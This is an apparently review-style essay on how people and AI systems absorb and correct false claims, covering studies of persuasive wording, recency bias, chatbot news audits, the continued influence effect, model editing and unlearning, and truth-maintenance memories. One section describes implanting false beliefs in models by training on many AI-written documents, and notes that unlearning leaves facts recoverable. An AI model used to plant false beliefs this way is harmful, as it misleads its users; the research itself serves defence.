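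Other wrong-way moves are probably noise. When Jhang asked the same question twice, the local Qwen3 model's estimates differed by almost 10 points on average, and GPT-6.1 Sol's by about two. If hearsay moves an estimate less, random variation of this size will more often make the estimate appear to move the wrong way. The increase in wrong-way moves may therefore be partly a side effect of the smaller movement, and it is weaker evidence than the smaller movement that models misread hearsay.

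Models also respond to wording that has nothing to do with evidence. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on nearly 66,000 false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, phrased in 19 ways. A model counted as persuaded only if it then affirmed the false statement and denied the true one. Appeals to authority were among the more persuasive phrasings, while "might be" and "my brother believes" were among the less persuasive, as they should be. But commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and the tone adults use with small children also worked unusually well, though neither gives any reason to believe the claim.

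Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, were harder to persuade. The largest model tested had about 30 billion weights, so the leading commercial models may be even harder to persuade. But anyone who writes a web page can choose its wording. A system could remove the advantage of persuasive wording by rewriting each retrieved claim plainly, with its source and the source's stated evidence, before comparing it with others.

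### Newer dates

Recency bias is easy to test because researchers can change an item's date and nothing else. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages by how well they answered a search question. They then added an invented publication date to each passage and had the models rank them again. They dated the last-ranked passage 1 January 2025 and went back one year for each higher rank, so the top passage appeared to be from 1926. A model unaffected by dates would have kept roughly the same order.

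The models showed a real but modest bias toward newer passages. The average passage moved between 1.8 and 5.3 places, depending on the model and the set of questions, and the average date of the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer. Sorting purely by date would have made the top ten 90 years newer. The largest single move, an extreme case, was 95 places in a ranking by GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o and the larger Qwen model showed less bias than most of the smaller models.

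Even these averages may be a little high. The top ten passages started with the oldest dates, so replacing any of them with a lower-ranked passage, for whatever reason, would have made the group newer. In a simpler test that avoids part of this problem, Fang and colleagues gave four open models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then dated the passage the model preferred to 1980 and the other to 2025. Depending on the model, this reversed up to a quarter of the choices on average. Dates seem to matter most when little else separates two passages, which is often the case with competing accounts of the same event.

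All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are not a good estimate for the models of late 2026, but the incentive to exploit the bias remains. Fang and colleagues point out that most web page updates are trivial but reset the displayed date, and website owners have long used this to rise in search results.

Preferring newer pages can be right, since some facts change quickly. But a system could hide the pages' dates from the ranking step when a question is about something that never changes, such as a birth date.

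### Same-day news

Experiments with invented claims don't test search, where commercial chatbots make most of their mistakes. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from new articles on each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). The questions covered details such as a figure, a place or a speaker's name. The test produced 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions.

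| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

The best scores are impressive, given that the BBC had reported the events only hours earlier. Suzgun and colleagues cite older tests of this type in which the best systems scored roughly 70% to 80%. The ranking of the top models is less meaningful, because Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions and may have phrased them in ways that suited it.

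Multiple choice makes the task easier. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would score 20%, yet models with web search turned off got 51% to 61%. They could evidently rule out many wrong options without access to the news. When the same questions were asked without options in a one-day comparison in April, scores fell by 16% to 17% on average, and by 11% to 13% for the best systems. Most people ask chatbots open questions, so the open-form scores are closer to ordinary use.

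Over 70% of the 1,497 wrong answers came from retrieval failures. Stanford HAI reports that in 38.8% of them the chatbot found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in another 32.7% it answered from a different source on the same subject. When a chatbot did find a correct source, it almost always read it correctly, so better reasoning alone would have prevented only a minority of the errors.

Some of these errors are really conflicts between sources. The BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. The audit counted this as wrong because the question came from the BBC article, but it didn't establish which figure is right. The chatbot's clearer mistake was giving one figure without mentioning that another existed.

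Hindi had the lowest score on every model, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. The chatbots could read Hindi well enough, but their searches tended to return English pages. For questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A chatbot may therefore treat an event as poorly supported when only local newspapers have covered it in detail.

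The choice of the BBC also affected the results. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none, probably because the BBC restricts AI companies from collecting its pages and some comply more strictly than others. Claude still scored 90%, which suggests that most of the details were available elsewhere, though they might not be for a story from a small local newspaper.

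A 2025 audit gives a much worse impression because it judged more than factual accuracy. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 open answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 45% had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading citations, appeared in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems in 20%. An answer with every fact right could still fail for crediting the wrong outlet, but it would have counted as correct in the Stanford audit. The accuracy figure is therefore the closer comparison, though it comes from older products.

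### When the question contains a mistake

People often misremember the news, so Suzgun and colleagues also added one false detail to some of the American and Canadian questions, such as a remark attributed to the wrong person. Four leading chatbots had answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly. On the altered questions, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

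Models that were better at noticing false details were not always better at answering correctly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% but answered 46% correctly. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but answered the most questions correctly, because its searches often found the right facts anyway. The models in Pradhan and Goley's office conversation also sometimes noticed an impossible statistic and still relied on it.

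Training chatbots to challenge the premises of questions more often would not necessarily help, because they can also reject true premises, as ChatGPT did when it denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro. A fair test needs questions with surprising but true premises as well as questions with ordinary but false ones. Otherwise, a chatbot could raise its score by objecting more often.

Full Fact tested chatbots on false claims already circulating. From February 2026, its staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact check on it, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. One recorded error can cover several chatbots, as when ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane.

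In the second round of questions, some chatbots used new, reliable sources to correct their errors. Once the fact check of the Ryanair picture was online, every chatbot that had been wrong about it gave the right answer. In other cases, only some chatbots corrected themselves. After Full Fact debunked an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to correct themselves, but two other Gemini models still called the image real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

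OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had used an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model, and OpenAI said this was not the typical experience of ChatGPT. OpenAI also noted that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. The second objection is serious because 27 of the 33 errors before publication concerned pictures or videos. A chatbot that couldn't open the post may have been guessing at what it showed. It should then have said that it couldn't see the picture or video, so its answers were still wrong, but they are poor evidence of how well it recognizes fakes.

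Google complained that the test used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel. The complaint is fair for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, but Full Fact also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made several of the errors. Google added that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them later. Full Fact's articles were online and available to the website by then, so the later results don't show how it would have answered on the first day.

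The 39 mistakes can't be turned into an error rate because Full Fact doesn't list the number of questions. The questions also covered only claims that had fooled enough people to need a fact check. The trial is better evidence about corrections. Some chatbots reflected them within days, while others kept repeating the error.

### Are chatbots getting better at resisting falsehoods?

In August 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, found that the leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of their answers to its questions. A year later the figure was 35%. In August 2026, an experiment by NPR and NewsGuard found that popular chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign governments. The AI summaries at the top of search results also rejected these stories most of the time, but less often than the chatbots did.

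An earlier test makes it unsafe to conclude that chatbots got worse for a year and then improved. In June 2024, NewsGuard found chatbots repeating falsehoods in about a third of their responses. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that the rate nearly halved in two months and then doubled.

| Test | Falsehoods repeated | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | About a third | 19 false stories from one Russian network |
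| August 2024 | 18% | False claims in the news |
| August 2025 | 35% | A newer set of false claims in the news |
| August 2026, with NPR | A minority | False stories spread by foreign governments |

Differences in subject alone could explain much of the variation. The Russian network consisted of 167 websites that posed as local news outlets, so a chatbot that searched for one of its stories might find several pages that appeared to confirm it. A false claim that major newspapers have already debunked is much easier to reject.

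The measured rate of false answers also depends on how the questions are asked. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* says the June 2024 test used prompts that asked neutrally about a claim, prompts that assumed it was true, and prompts that openly requested disinformation. A chatbot that writes a false article on request may not have mistaken the claim for fact. Suppose a chatbot repeats the falsehood for 5% of neutral questions, 20% of leading ones and 80% of malicious requests. With equal numbers of each, its overall rate is 35%, but someone asking a neutral question would get a false answer only one time in 20.

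Fewer refusals explain part of the rise in false replies between 2024 and 2025. In August 2024 the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions, often because they had no information on recent events. A year later, with web search widely available, they answered all of them. Among answered questions, the share of false replies rose from 26% (18 in 69) to 35%. If the chatbots had stopped declining but kept their 2024 error rate on answered questions, the share of false replies across all questions would still have risen from 18% to 26%, almost half of the actual increase. The rest could reflect unreliable search results, harder claims or both.

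The scoring hid this change. The Independent reports that the June 2024 test counted both refusals and correct debunkings as "No Misinformation", but only a debunking helps someone who wants to know whether a report is true. A refusal is better than a falsehood, but a system that refused every question about recent events would get a perfect score and be useless for news.

Researchers could measure a trend by asking old and new models the same questions on the same day, with the same search results. That would separate changes in the models from changes in the claims. It would miss improvements in the search systems, though, and those systems caused most of the errors in the Stanford audit.

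## Why do corrections fail to undo what was learned first?

In Full Fact's trial, some chatbots kept repeating an error after a reliable correction was online. People also keep reasoning from information after learning that it was false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. AI models show something similar in some situations, but in others they make the opposite mistake and give up too much of what they learned earlier.

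### The warehouse fire

*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) describes the classic experiment, in which 81 students at the University of Michigan received a series of short messages about the investigation of a warehouse fire. Later studies usually cite the fuller account that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994.

Most of the students read in the sixth message that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some of them read in the thirteenth message that the closet had actually been empty. Part of that group then read in the next message about gasoline-soaked rags, which suggested arson. The students later answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. The table shows the average number of their answers that fitted each cause.

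| What the students read | Answers that fit paint and gas | Answers that fit arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, with no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The plain correction changed almost nothing, although 95% of the students who received it could recall it. When signs of arson came with the correction, the average fell most of the way to that of students who had never read about paint or gas. (Those students still scored 2.10, probably because any answer that blamed carelessness counted.) But even then, students who had read about the paint and gas mentioned them about as often as the others did, so the new explanation changed their conclusions more than it changed what came to mind.

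Direct questions can hide the effect. In another experiment in the same paper, 65% of 61 students made at least one unqualified reference to the paint and gas, but only 13% blamed them when asked outright what was responsible for the fire. A test of whether a correction has worked, on a person or an AI model, should therefore include indirect questions.

The effect can be unfair to innocent people. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a similar story, in which a waterworks shuts down because of dead fish and an early report blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals. A later passage clears the company, but readers still tend to agree that it should take responsibility.

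### A missing cause or a missing correction

Johnson and Seifert thought that people hold on to a false claim when it explains something. If the closet was empty, the explosions and toxic fumes no longer have a cause, so many readers go back to the false claim because it is the only explanation they have. Arson works as a replacement because it explains the same facts.

To test this, they moved the paint and gas to a store across the street, where the materials could hardly have started the fire. Students who read this version averaged only 1.13 answers that fitted paint and gas, compared with 3.88 when the materials were in the closet and 3.40 when a later message corrected that claim. Since 80% of them could still recall what the store sold, being easy to remember was not enough, and the claim also had to help explain the fire.

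The other main explanation is that people recall the false claim without recalling its correction at the right moment. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) found some support for this by repeating the warehouse experiment online. One group read about the paint and gas only in the message denying that they had been there. These readers had no chance to build an explanation around the claim before learning it was false, so the correction shouldn't have left a gap in their account. They still referred to the claim about as often as people who had first read it as fact.

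Poor recall can't be the whole explanation either. In Johnson and Seifert's experiment, the students who read about arson were less likely to remember the correction than those who received it alone (75% against 95%), but they relied on the false claim much less. With only about 20 students in each group, the difference in recall may be chance. Still, it is hard to see how recall alone could explain why the arson group relied on the false claim so much less when it remembered the correction no better. Both explanations are probably right for some people and some stories.

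### What makes a correction work better

The best-known advice is to supply another cause, which follows directly from the idea of a gap. The evidence for this advice is weaker than its reputation. Connor Desai and Reimers tested a correction that included the signs of arson in two of their four experiments. Both times, it clearly reduced references to the paint and gas, but it was not clearly better than a plain correction. The results of one experiment leaned slightly towards no difference between the two corrections, and in the other, two statistical methods disagreed about whether there was one. The groups that received corrections had only 20 to 25 people each.

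The plain correction also had unpredictable effects, making a significant difference in two of the four experiments, once when people wrote their own answers and once when they divided points among ready-made ones. Johnson and Seifert's finding that a plain correction does almost nothing is therefore one of a range of results. An alternative cause is still worth giving when there is one, since it takes only a sentence and readers will want to know it anyway, but nobody should invent one to make a correction more convincing.

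It also helps to repeat the error in the correction, apparently because readers notice the conflict when the old and new versions are side by side. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that found this benefit, although researchers once worried that repetition would make a false claim more familiar and so more believable. The paper also reports an experiment that tracked the eye movements of 74 students reading short news stories. The students worked harder on a passage that corrected the cause of an event, and read faster overall when the correction included a reminder of the original claim. This supports repeating the mistake in newspaper corrections rather than leaving it out.

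Explaining how the error came about may not make a correction more effective. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (2022), Connor Desai and Reimers told some of 365 people that the claim about the paint and gas had been a lie and others that it had been an honest mistake. Both corrections worked, but the study found no evidence that either worked better than just stating that the claim was false. Explaining why the claim is wrong seems more useful. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that debunking works best when it includes a detailed explanation of this kind.

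*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim. They worked less well when that source was credible, when people had heard the claim several times, or when the correction came late. A false report that a famous news organization published and many others copied is therefore among the hardest to correct, and a correction has the best chance of working if it comes from the original outlet.

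### How much do corrections help?

*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues, combined the results of many experiments and put the effect of a correction at a d of 1.14 to 1.33. The d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers. If answers follow a bell curve, about nine in ten people who hadn't seen the correction believed the false claim more strongly than the average person who had. The false claim still had a good deal of influence after the correction, with a d of 0.75 to 1.06.

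Walter and Tukachinsky also measured the influence that remained after a correction, but their result converts to a d of only about 0.1. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found a moderate overall benefit from corrections, equivalent to a d of about 0.75. The benefit was much smaller for real-world misinformation (about 0.3) than for stories researchers had made up (about 1.1). People may know and care more about real subjects, and may have heard the false claim many times before a researcher corrects it. Studies using the warehouse fire and similar invented stories could therefore overstate how well corrections work on the news.

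Researchers have also argued about whether corrections work at all for claims about science. In 2023, a meta-analysis by Chan and Dolores Albarracin found an average effect small enough that it could have been chance (0.11 after later fixes to the data). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this average combined measures of how far a correction had reduced a false belief with measures of how much of the belief was left, entered with a minus sign.

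Suppose a false claim raises people's belief in something from 30 to 70 on a 100-point scale, and a correction lowers it to 50. Measured against the original belief, the result is +20. Measured against the belief just before the correction, it is −20. The average is zero, although the correction undid half the damage. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to averaging the weight a dieter lost with the weight the dieter failed to lose. When Simmons separated the two measurements, corrections reduced false beliefs by 0.48, and 0.39 remained.

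Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that their question was whether corrections defeat misinformation, and that only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. They put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39, well below the 2017 figure. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which a correction failed, which would make even 0.39 too high. Their combined measure is legitimate for that question, but most readers would take "not successful" to mean that corrections had no effect, when the data show that they had some. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages because the underlying studies differ so much. That goes a bit far, since nearly all of them found that corrections help and that some of the misinformation's influence remains.

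Sometimes a retracted claim has no lasting influence. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) had people form an impression of a man called John from 27 statements about his behavior. One was damning, for example that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and the researchers later retracted it for some participants. To make the accusation harder to give up, they also included a statement that fitted it, such as that John had visited a marriage therapist. In one of three experiments, the retracted accusation still counted against John. In the other two, people disregarded it completely. The mixed results suggest that people give up a false claim more easily when another fact merely fits it than when the claim explains an event that needs a cause, such as an explosion.

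### When evidence disappears from a conversation

An AI model that receives a correction during a conversation has an advantage over the students, because the claim and the correction are both still in its input. In November 2026, Park and colleagues tested how ten open models with 4 to 32 billion weights handled such corrections.

Their simplest task was to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. In one case, A had 7 points, B had 9 and C had 5, and B had priority, so the answer was B. The researchers then withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again. The answer was still B, but now because B had the highest score. In a matching set of cases, another candidate had the highest score, so the answer had to change.

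All the models' first answers were right. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. They over-corrected, dropping a correct conclusion along with one of the reasons for it. Some of their explanations show that they made this mistake by treating a candidate who had lost priority as eliminated and comparing only the other two.

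Writing a brief reason before answering raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5% and hardly affected the other cases. Telling five of the models to consider the remaining evidence helped less, adding 8.6 points on this task and an average of 3.2 points across four tasks. Further training brought the same five models to about 99%, but it added only 2 to 6 points on the other tasks in cases where the answer should stay the same. The models probably learned this puzzle better than they learned to reconsider evidence.

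Larger models were not always better at keeping a right answer. Without further training or written reasons, the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights kept the right answer 17% of the time, compared with 29% for the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model and 91% for a Llama model with 8 billion. The pattern also varied between tasks. The models over-corrected on two sets of logic problems, although they had initially got many of those wrong. On a task that involved tracking a changing situation, they did slightly worse when the answer should change (56.4%) than when it should stay the same (64.5%). The results therefore don't show that models over-correct in general, and stronger models may do so less.

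At first sight, the models and the students made opposite mistakes. The students kept using a claim that had lost its support, while the models abandoned an answer that still had some. Part of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. Park and colleagues asked directly and at once, and students also did well when Johnson and Seifert asked them directly. But neither explanation of the human effect fits the models' error. The models still had the scores in front of them, so they didn't need to recall anything, and the highest score filled any gap left by the lost priority.

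### When AI models write from one another's articles

Outside a single conversation, one system's output can become another's source. In *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026), four models wrote short articles about 12 facts over five rounds. One fact was the location of a 2015 NASA briefing about Mars, which took place in Washington, though most of the source material placed it in Houston.

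Each writer received twelve items at a time. Six supported the false version, two supported the true one, two gave background, and Liu varied the remaining two. From the third round on, one set of writers received their own model's previous articles as those two items, and the other set received more outside material, three-quarters of it false.

By the last round, the writers of the first set of articles were more cautious about the false claim than those of the second, but they repeated it more often. Of the 96 articles in each set, 92 in the first contained the complete claim, compared with 85 in the second. Only 14 in the first set endorsed it, compared with 22 in the second.

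Attribution can let an accurate article pass on a mistake. One article reported that "Most community posts place the event in Houston" and that others placed it in Washington. It accurately described the posts, but it also gave the next writer enough information to repeat the mistake.

| Wording in the article | Endorses the error? | Can the next writer copy the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The briefing was in Washington | No | No |
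| The briefing was in Houston | Yes | Yes |
| Most posts place it in Houston, others in Washington | No | Yes |
| Posts that place it in Houston are wrong | No | Yes, but with the correction |

Across the four models, the Houston claim appeared without being rejected in all eight final articles when writers reused earlier articles, and in six of eight when they didn't. Endorsements of it fell from two to none. A fact-checker who looked only for false statements in the writer's own voice would have passed all eight. Attributing a claim is still better than stating it as fact, but an article that leaves a dispute open should give readers and later writers some way to settle it.

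The increase in false claims is better supported than the fall in endorsement. Liu's 95% interval for the increase runs from about 2 to 14 points. The interval for endorsement runs from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 6, so the fall could be due to chance. Six of the seven additional articles with a false claim came from one model, Kimi-K2.6. AI models did the scoring, though Liu checked samples and a second model's scores showed changes in the same direction.

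The conditions were also harsh, since false items outnumbered true ones by three to one, the sources were barely identifiable, and nobody asked the writers to check anything. Even so, no final article repeated the claim that Bill Clinton was the 43rd president, rather than the 42nd, without rejecting it. But 15 of 16 repeated, without rejecting it, a birth date for the guitarist Carlos Santana that was one year off. Clinton's correct number had probably appeared often enough in the training data for the models to resist the false one.

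Liu then removed the errors from earlier articles. In the Houston example, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location", and the rest of the article stayed the same. The edits made little difference. Across the 12 facts, the next writers repeated the complete error without rejecting it in 35 of 48 articles when working from the original text and 36 of 48 when working from the edited text. In a second run, the count was 36 of 48 for both. One model, working from an edited article, reproduced the original sentence about Houston word for word.

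This result is less discouraging than it looks, because the writers could still find Houston in the outside material and more than half of the earlier articles were left unchanged because they didn't qualify for editing. In a separate test case, where the false detail was part of a quotation, removing it stopped one model from repeating the error in both runs. Cleaning up old articles may well work if they are the only place where a new writer will find the mistake. It will do little if other copies are still circulating, which is why Reuters asks its clients to take down a withdrawn story as well as deleting its own copy.

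### When the claim is in the weights

A claim that a model learned in training isn't stored as a sentence that someone can find and delete, and it can also affect answers on other subjects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Chen Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 unusual short texts and looked for side effects. For example, a model that learned a text using "vermilion" in a strange setting might start giving vermilion as the color of unrelated things.

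The lower the probability a model assigned to a word before training, the further the word tended to spread afterwards. This effect depended on surprise, regardless of whether the text was true, so accurate news of an astonishing event could cause it as easily as a hoax. Sun and colleagues reduced the effect by 50% to 95%, either by rewording the text to lead up to the surprising word more gradually or by discarding the largest changes to the weights. The models still learned the text. Both methods limit the side effects of learning a claim, but a developer still has to decide whether the model should learn it.

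In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply models believe false facts that researchers have implanted in them. Under their criteria, a model that believes, for instance, that a bridge has fallen should plan routes around it and stand by the claim when a user challenges it or asks it to check its reasoning. Its internal activity should also resemble its activity for facts it learned normally.

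By these standards, stating the fact in a prompt or directly editing selected weights produced only a shallow belief. Training on many AI-written documents that took the fact for granted often produced a belief that behaved much like real knowledge. This worked less well for claims that contradicted basic facts about the world. The model dropped those claims when questioned, and the researchers could distinguish them from real knowledge by examining the model's internals.

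The successful method is worrying for a continually updated system because ordinary training can resemble it. If many web pages repeat a plausible error as background, as Liu's writers sometimes did, a developer who trains on those pages is doing roughly what Slocum and colleagues did on purpose. Believable errors, such as a birth date that is wrong by a year, are the most likely to take hold. A developer could use the same method to teach a correction by training on many documents that assume the true version, which would probably work much better than a single notice of the error.

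Direct edits are quicker, but they tend to change one answer without changing related ones. If a developer edits a model to name Carl Dahl instead of Anna Berg as prime minister, the model should also name Dahl's spouse when asked who is married to the prime minister, but it may still name Berg's. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits for such consequences in 2023 and found that the editing methods often failed to produce them. Supplying the new fact in the prompt worked better in their tests, but Slocum and colleagues later found that facts supplied this way hold up poorly when someone challenges them.

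Edits may be less reliable than early research suggested, even for the edited fact. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues found a success rate of 38.5% under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. Many earlier tests made the task far too easy by feeding the model the correct answer one word at a time while checking whether it could predict the next word. The methods also broke down after about a thousand edits in a row, and a system that follows the news could need that many fairly quickly.

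Training a model to forget has a similar weakness. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) took models that had apparently forgotten a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models' accuracy on the other facts then rose to 88% of its original level. The forgetting methods had mostly made the information harder to access without removing it.

Edited models resemble human memory most closely in this respect. A model that names the right prime minister but the wrong spouse is like a student who remembers that the closet was empty but still blames gas cylinders for the explosions. In both cases, the correction changed the answer to the direct question but not the conclusions that depended on it, so indirect questions reveal the problem.

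Corrections probably fail for different reasons in people and in models. Johnson and Seifert's students seem to have kept the false claim because they needed it to make sense of the fire. Nothing in the editing experiments suggests that a model relies on the fact about Berg's spouse to explain anything else. A simpler explanation is that training had shaped the model's answers to many related questions, and the edit changed only some of them. Methods that work on people, such as offering another cause, may therefore not help correct a fact in a model's weights.

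AI systems also have remedies that people lack. A user can start a new conversation that doesn't contain the false claim, whereas the students could not erase the sixth message from memory. A developer can go back to a version of the weights saved before the model learned the claim, but the model then loses everything it has learned since. The developer also has to know when the model learned the claim and which training data contained it.

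## How can a system store a claim so that it can be withdrawn?

A system that keeps claims outside the model's weights, in a database or a file of notes, can remove one without losing the rest. To do this properly, it also needs to record what each claim is based on and what else depends on it.

### Truth maintenance

In his 1978 master's thesis at MIT, Jon Doyle worked out how to keep such records, according to *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990). A truth maintenance system is a separate module that manages the beliefs of a larger program. It stores each belief with one or more justifications, which list the other beliefs that support it. It labels a belief "in" if at least one justification holds and "out" if none does.

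Suppose the travel system in the flood example has four beliefs, and that either report would be enough to establish the collapse.

| Belief | Justification |
|---|---|
| A. A local site has reported that the bridge collapsed | The site's page |
| B. An engineer on the riverbank has reported the same | A phone call |
| C. The bridge has collapsed | A alone, or B alone |
| D. Buses need the northern detour | C |

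If the local site retracts its story, A no longer counts as evidence, but the engineer's report still supports C, so the system keeps C and D. If the engineer then withdraws the report, C loses its last support and the system drops both C and D. It no longer accepts that the bridge fell, but it doesn't conclude that the bridge is standing. It also keeps the old justifications, so if the engineer turns out to have been right, it can restore C and D without deriving them again.

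The language models tested by Park and colleagues often dropped an answer that still had other support. A truth maintenance system won't do this if its justifications are complete. It can also catch circular support. Suppose a writer for a website infers from the buses' detour that the bridge must be down, and the system adds this as another reason to believe C. Once both reports are withdrawn, C and D would be each other's only support. Doyle's method prevents this by requiring a chain of justifications from each belief back to a premise that doesn't rely on the belief itself.

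The programs of the 1970s drew conclusions by explicit rules, so they could easily log their reasons. A language model that reads a web page and writes a note doesn't log its reasons unless a developer asks it to. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a memory called Tether that records these reasons. They tested it on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents had to check that items such as software libraries passed verification before publishing them.

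A library can stop passing because of something else it relies on. For example, weeks after an agent checks a library, a user may mention that somebody has revoked a signing key it depends on. The agent's note that the library passed was true when written, and the user doesn't mention the library. With ordinary notes, agents published 62% of the items that had failed for an indirect reason like this. Tether stores the exact versions that each result rests on and withdraws the result if any of them fails, which cut the figure to 0.3%. It also needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything again. Discarding every stored result after any failure was just as safe, but took 32% more checks than Tether.

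A language model wrote Tether's links, and it found 99.8% of them when a conversation stated the dependency next to the result. When the dependency and the result came up in separate conversations, the share of unsafe publications rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. News is usually closer to this harder case, because few stories list everything they depend on.

### Two dates and three ranks

A database can also record both when a fact held in the world and when the database contained it. Suppose Carl Dahl replaced Anna Berg as prime minister on Monday, and the system learned this on Wednesday, along with Berg's true birth year.

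| Claim | When it held | When the database contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Berg is prime minister | 2021 onwards | 2021 to Wednesday |
| Berg is prime minister | 2021 to Monday | Wednesday onwards |
| Dahl is prime minister | Monday onwards | Wednesday onwards |
| Berg was born in 1961 | Doesn't change | 2021 to Wednesday |
| Berg was born in 1963 | Doesn't change | Wednesday onwards |

If someone asks on Thursday who was prime minister on Tuesday, the answer is Dahl. If they ask why the system named Berg on Tuesday, the first row shows that the system had not yet recorded the change. The table also separates an update, which adds an end date to Berg's time in office, from a revision, which removes the 1961 birth year from the database.

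Wikidata, the public database that supplies many facts to Wikipedia, handles old and mistaken claims with ranks. *Help:Ranking* explains that every statement starts as "normal" and that editors can mark it "preferred" or "deprecated". According to a developers' discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, queries and infoboxes use preferred statements by default, or normal ones if none are preferred. An editor would mark Dahl as preferred and leave Berg as normal, with an end date. The editor would mark the 1961 birth year as deprecated, because that rank is for errors.

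Deprecated statements stay visible, and editors can attach a reason. One standard reason for deprecating a date of death is "person found to be alive". An entry like this for Gabrielle Giffords would help stop a later editor or program from adding the false date again after finding an old news story.

Wikidata editors haven't always given a reason for deprecating a statement. An old, undated count on Wikimedia Phabricator found about 50,000 deprecated statements, of which only about 400 had a reason. Wikidata has grown a great deal since then, so the share may be quite different now. Still, people tend to skip optional fields, so a system that needs a reason for every withdrawal should make the field compulsory.

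### How NELL's mistakes multiplied

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, shows what can happen when a program adds beliefs and has no good way to remove them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010 and left it reading the web around the clock. They gave it a few hundred categories and relations, such as "city" and "athlete plays for team", with 10 to 15 examples of each. Several components looked for phrases that appeared around the examples and used them to propose candidate beliefs. NELL promoted a candidate to a belief if one component assigned it very high confidence or if several proposed it. The new beliefs served as examples for the next round.

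After 67 days NELL had about 242,000 beliefs, and Andrew Carlson and colleagues estimated that 74% were right. The share that was right fell from 90% of the beliefs NELL promoted in the first third of its run to 71% in the second third and 57% in the last.

For example, NELL classified "Internet cookies" as baked goods. Because people write about deleting their Internet cookies, NELL began to classify other things that people delete, such as computer files, as baked goods too.

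The 2010 version of NELL never demoted a belief once it had promoted it, so each mistake went on producing others. Its components had all learned from the same promoted beliefs, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than it seemed. From June 2010 the researchers spent about five minutes on each category every two weeks, correcting obvious errors. But removing "Internet cookies" from the baked goods category doesn't remove "computer files", which NELL added because of the first mistake. A record of justifications would have linked the two mistakes.

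### Memories for AI agents

Developers of AI agents can now buy or download ready-made memory systems, such as Mem0, LangMem and Zep, which extract facts from conversations and retrieve them later. Some replace an old fact when a new one contradicts it. Zep and its underlying engine, Graphiti, keep both and record when a fact became true and when it stopped being true.
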